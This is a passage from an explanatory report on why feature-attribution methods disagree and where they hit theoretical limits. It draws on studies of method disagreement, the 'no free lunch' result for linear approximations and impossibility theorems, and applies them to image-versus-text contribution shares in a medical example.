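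Even when the analyst knows the whole function, the correct share may depend on how contribution is defined. Amit and colleagues also tested their method on Y = X₁ + 10X₂, where the two inputs were independent and varied equally, and they describe the true contributions as known. However, X₁ contributes about 9% if contribution is measured by typical size and about 1% if it is measured by variance. Their method correctly gave X₂ the larger share, but the formula alone doesn't determine how much larger that share should be. Simulations have the same limit for single features. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses them to test whether methods recover relevant features, and reports that a relevant feature can become irrelevant when the reference value changes.

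Another option is to remove the inputs that a method ranks highest, train a new model without them, and check whether accuracy falls more than when lower-ranked inputs are removed. With whole modalities, this is the retraining test from an earlier section. The test can penalise a correct measure of the original model's reliance, because the new model can get the missing information from another modality. Retraining also requires access to the training data and the model's design, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

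### How often feature attributions conflict

Disagreement is also common among methods that score single features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most counted it as a disagreement if the methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all thought the raw values weren't comparable between methods.

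The team then compared six methods, 15 pairs in all, on tables, news articles and photos. For a neural network that used seven features of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked them in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Agreement was worse on news articles, where every word is a feature. Most pairs put fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same position.

On photos, two methods that scored large regions agreed much more than two that scored single pixels. KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the input, scored regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored pixels, and the correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues infer that the size of the scored areas may affect disagreement, although the two comparisons also involve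 different methods.

These rates don't carry over directly to whole modalities. An image and a text can be ranked in only two ways, so two random rankings agree half the time. The results for large regions also give some reason to expect methods that treat each modality as one player, such as InterSHAP and CMA, to agree better. Pooling doesn't guarantee the same improvement. On the text-reliant digit classifier, input times gradient ranked text first for 12% of inputs and MM-SHAP did so for 97%, so the two methods disagreed on at least 85%.

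Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only when two methods share the same v(S), reference, path and way of altering inputs. Otherwise the methods calculate different quantities and need not agree. To investigate a conflict, they first check that both methods score the same output and divide the input into the same pieces. The LXMERT dispute fails this check. They are right that such a conflict doesn't prove either calculation faulty, but it still matters to a hospital that receives two different figures, both labelled "image contribution".

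Practitioners seem to have no standard way to choose between attribution methods that disagree. When Krishna and colleagues asked people how they resolve these disagreements, in 86% of the answers people either described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

### Different approximations of one model

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a mathematical reason for the conflicts. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a linear function, but over different sets of inputs and with different measures of error. The plain gradient approximates the model on inputs very close to the original, while integrated gradients with a zero reference does so on scaled-down copies of it. KernelSHAP, LIME and occlusion use versions of the input with some features switched off.

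Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem concerns models that no linear function can match on all inputs. However well an explanation fits such a model on one set of inputs, there is another set where its largest error is at least as big as the best possible linear function's largest error over all inputs. An explanation can therefore be called the best only for a specified set of inputs. They recommend choosing methods that, when the model is linear, recover it exactly.

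This carries over well to signed scores for whole modalities. In the X-ray example, the log-odds were 0, 3, 1 and 6. Any rule that starts from a base value and adds one fixed amount for the image and another for the text must miss at least one of these scores by 0.5 or more, because it cannot represent the interaction of 2. Solo effects fit the first three scores exactly and miss the last by 2. Leave-one-out effects, subtracted from the full score of 6, fit the last three and miss the first by 2. If the interaction were zero, both methods would fit all four scores and give the same effects.

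The result applies less directly to pooled percentages, because once an analyst takes absolute values and divides by a total, the numbers no longer approximate the model's output on any set of inputs. The result also doesn't directly cover attention mass, which is not one of the eight methods.

### When attribution does no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger limit for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, the standard Shapley method for features. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

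The theorem is about predicting what happens when a feature changes slightly. Suppose a feature's real value is 10 and its reference is 0. Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 5, then stays flat. Model B's output stays at 0 until the feature reaches 9, then rises steeply, reaching 1 at 10 and continuing to rise. Any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models, but a small change from 10 has no effect on model A and a large effect on model B.

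Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any local behaviours an analyst might want to tell apart, as long as the models are flexible enough and the reference includes values outside the range of interest. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the first condition. If a test uses only the attribution scores to choose between two behaviours, its worst-case rates of correctly recognising each one add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip achieves without the scores.

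A worst case could be rare in practice, so the team also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

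Bilodeau and colleagues state that the theorem extends to groups of features, so it also covers modalities. Pooling the scores into a percentage doesn't help, because it adds no information. A hospital therefore can't tell from a 40% image share whether slightly blurrier scans would change the predictions.

The theorem matters less when the analyst wants to know what happens without the scan, because the model's behaviour at the reference is then exactly what they want to know. A share alone still doesn't answer the question, since models with identical shares can lose very different amounts without the scan.

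As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and running the model on many altered inputs. Testing single features this way can take many runs. In their example, detecting whether a 10-pixel watermark affects a model at least 90% of the time, without false alarms, takes about 20,000 runs. Questions about whole modalities usually take far fewer. With a fixed reference, testing the loss of a scan takes two runs per patient, as does testing one level of blur.
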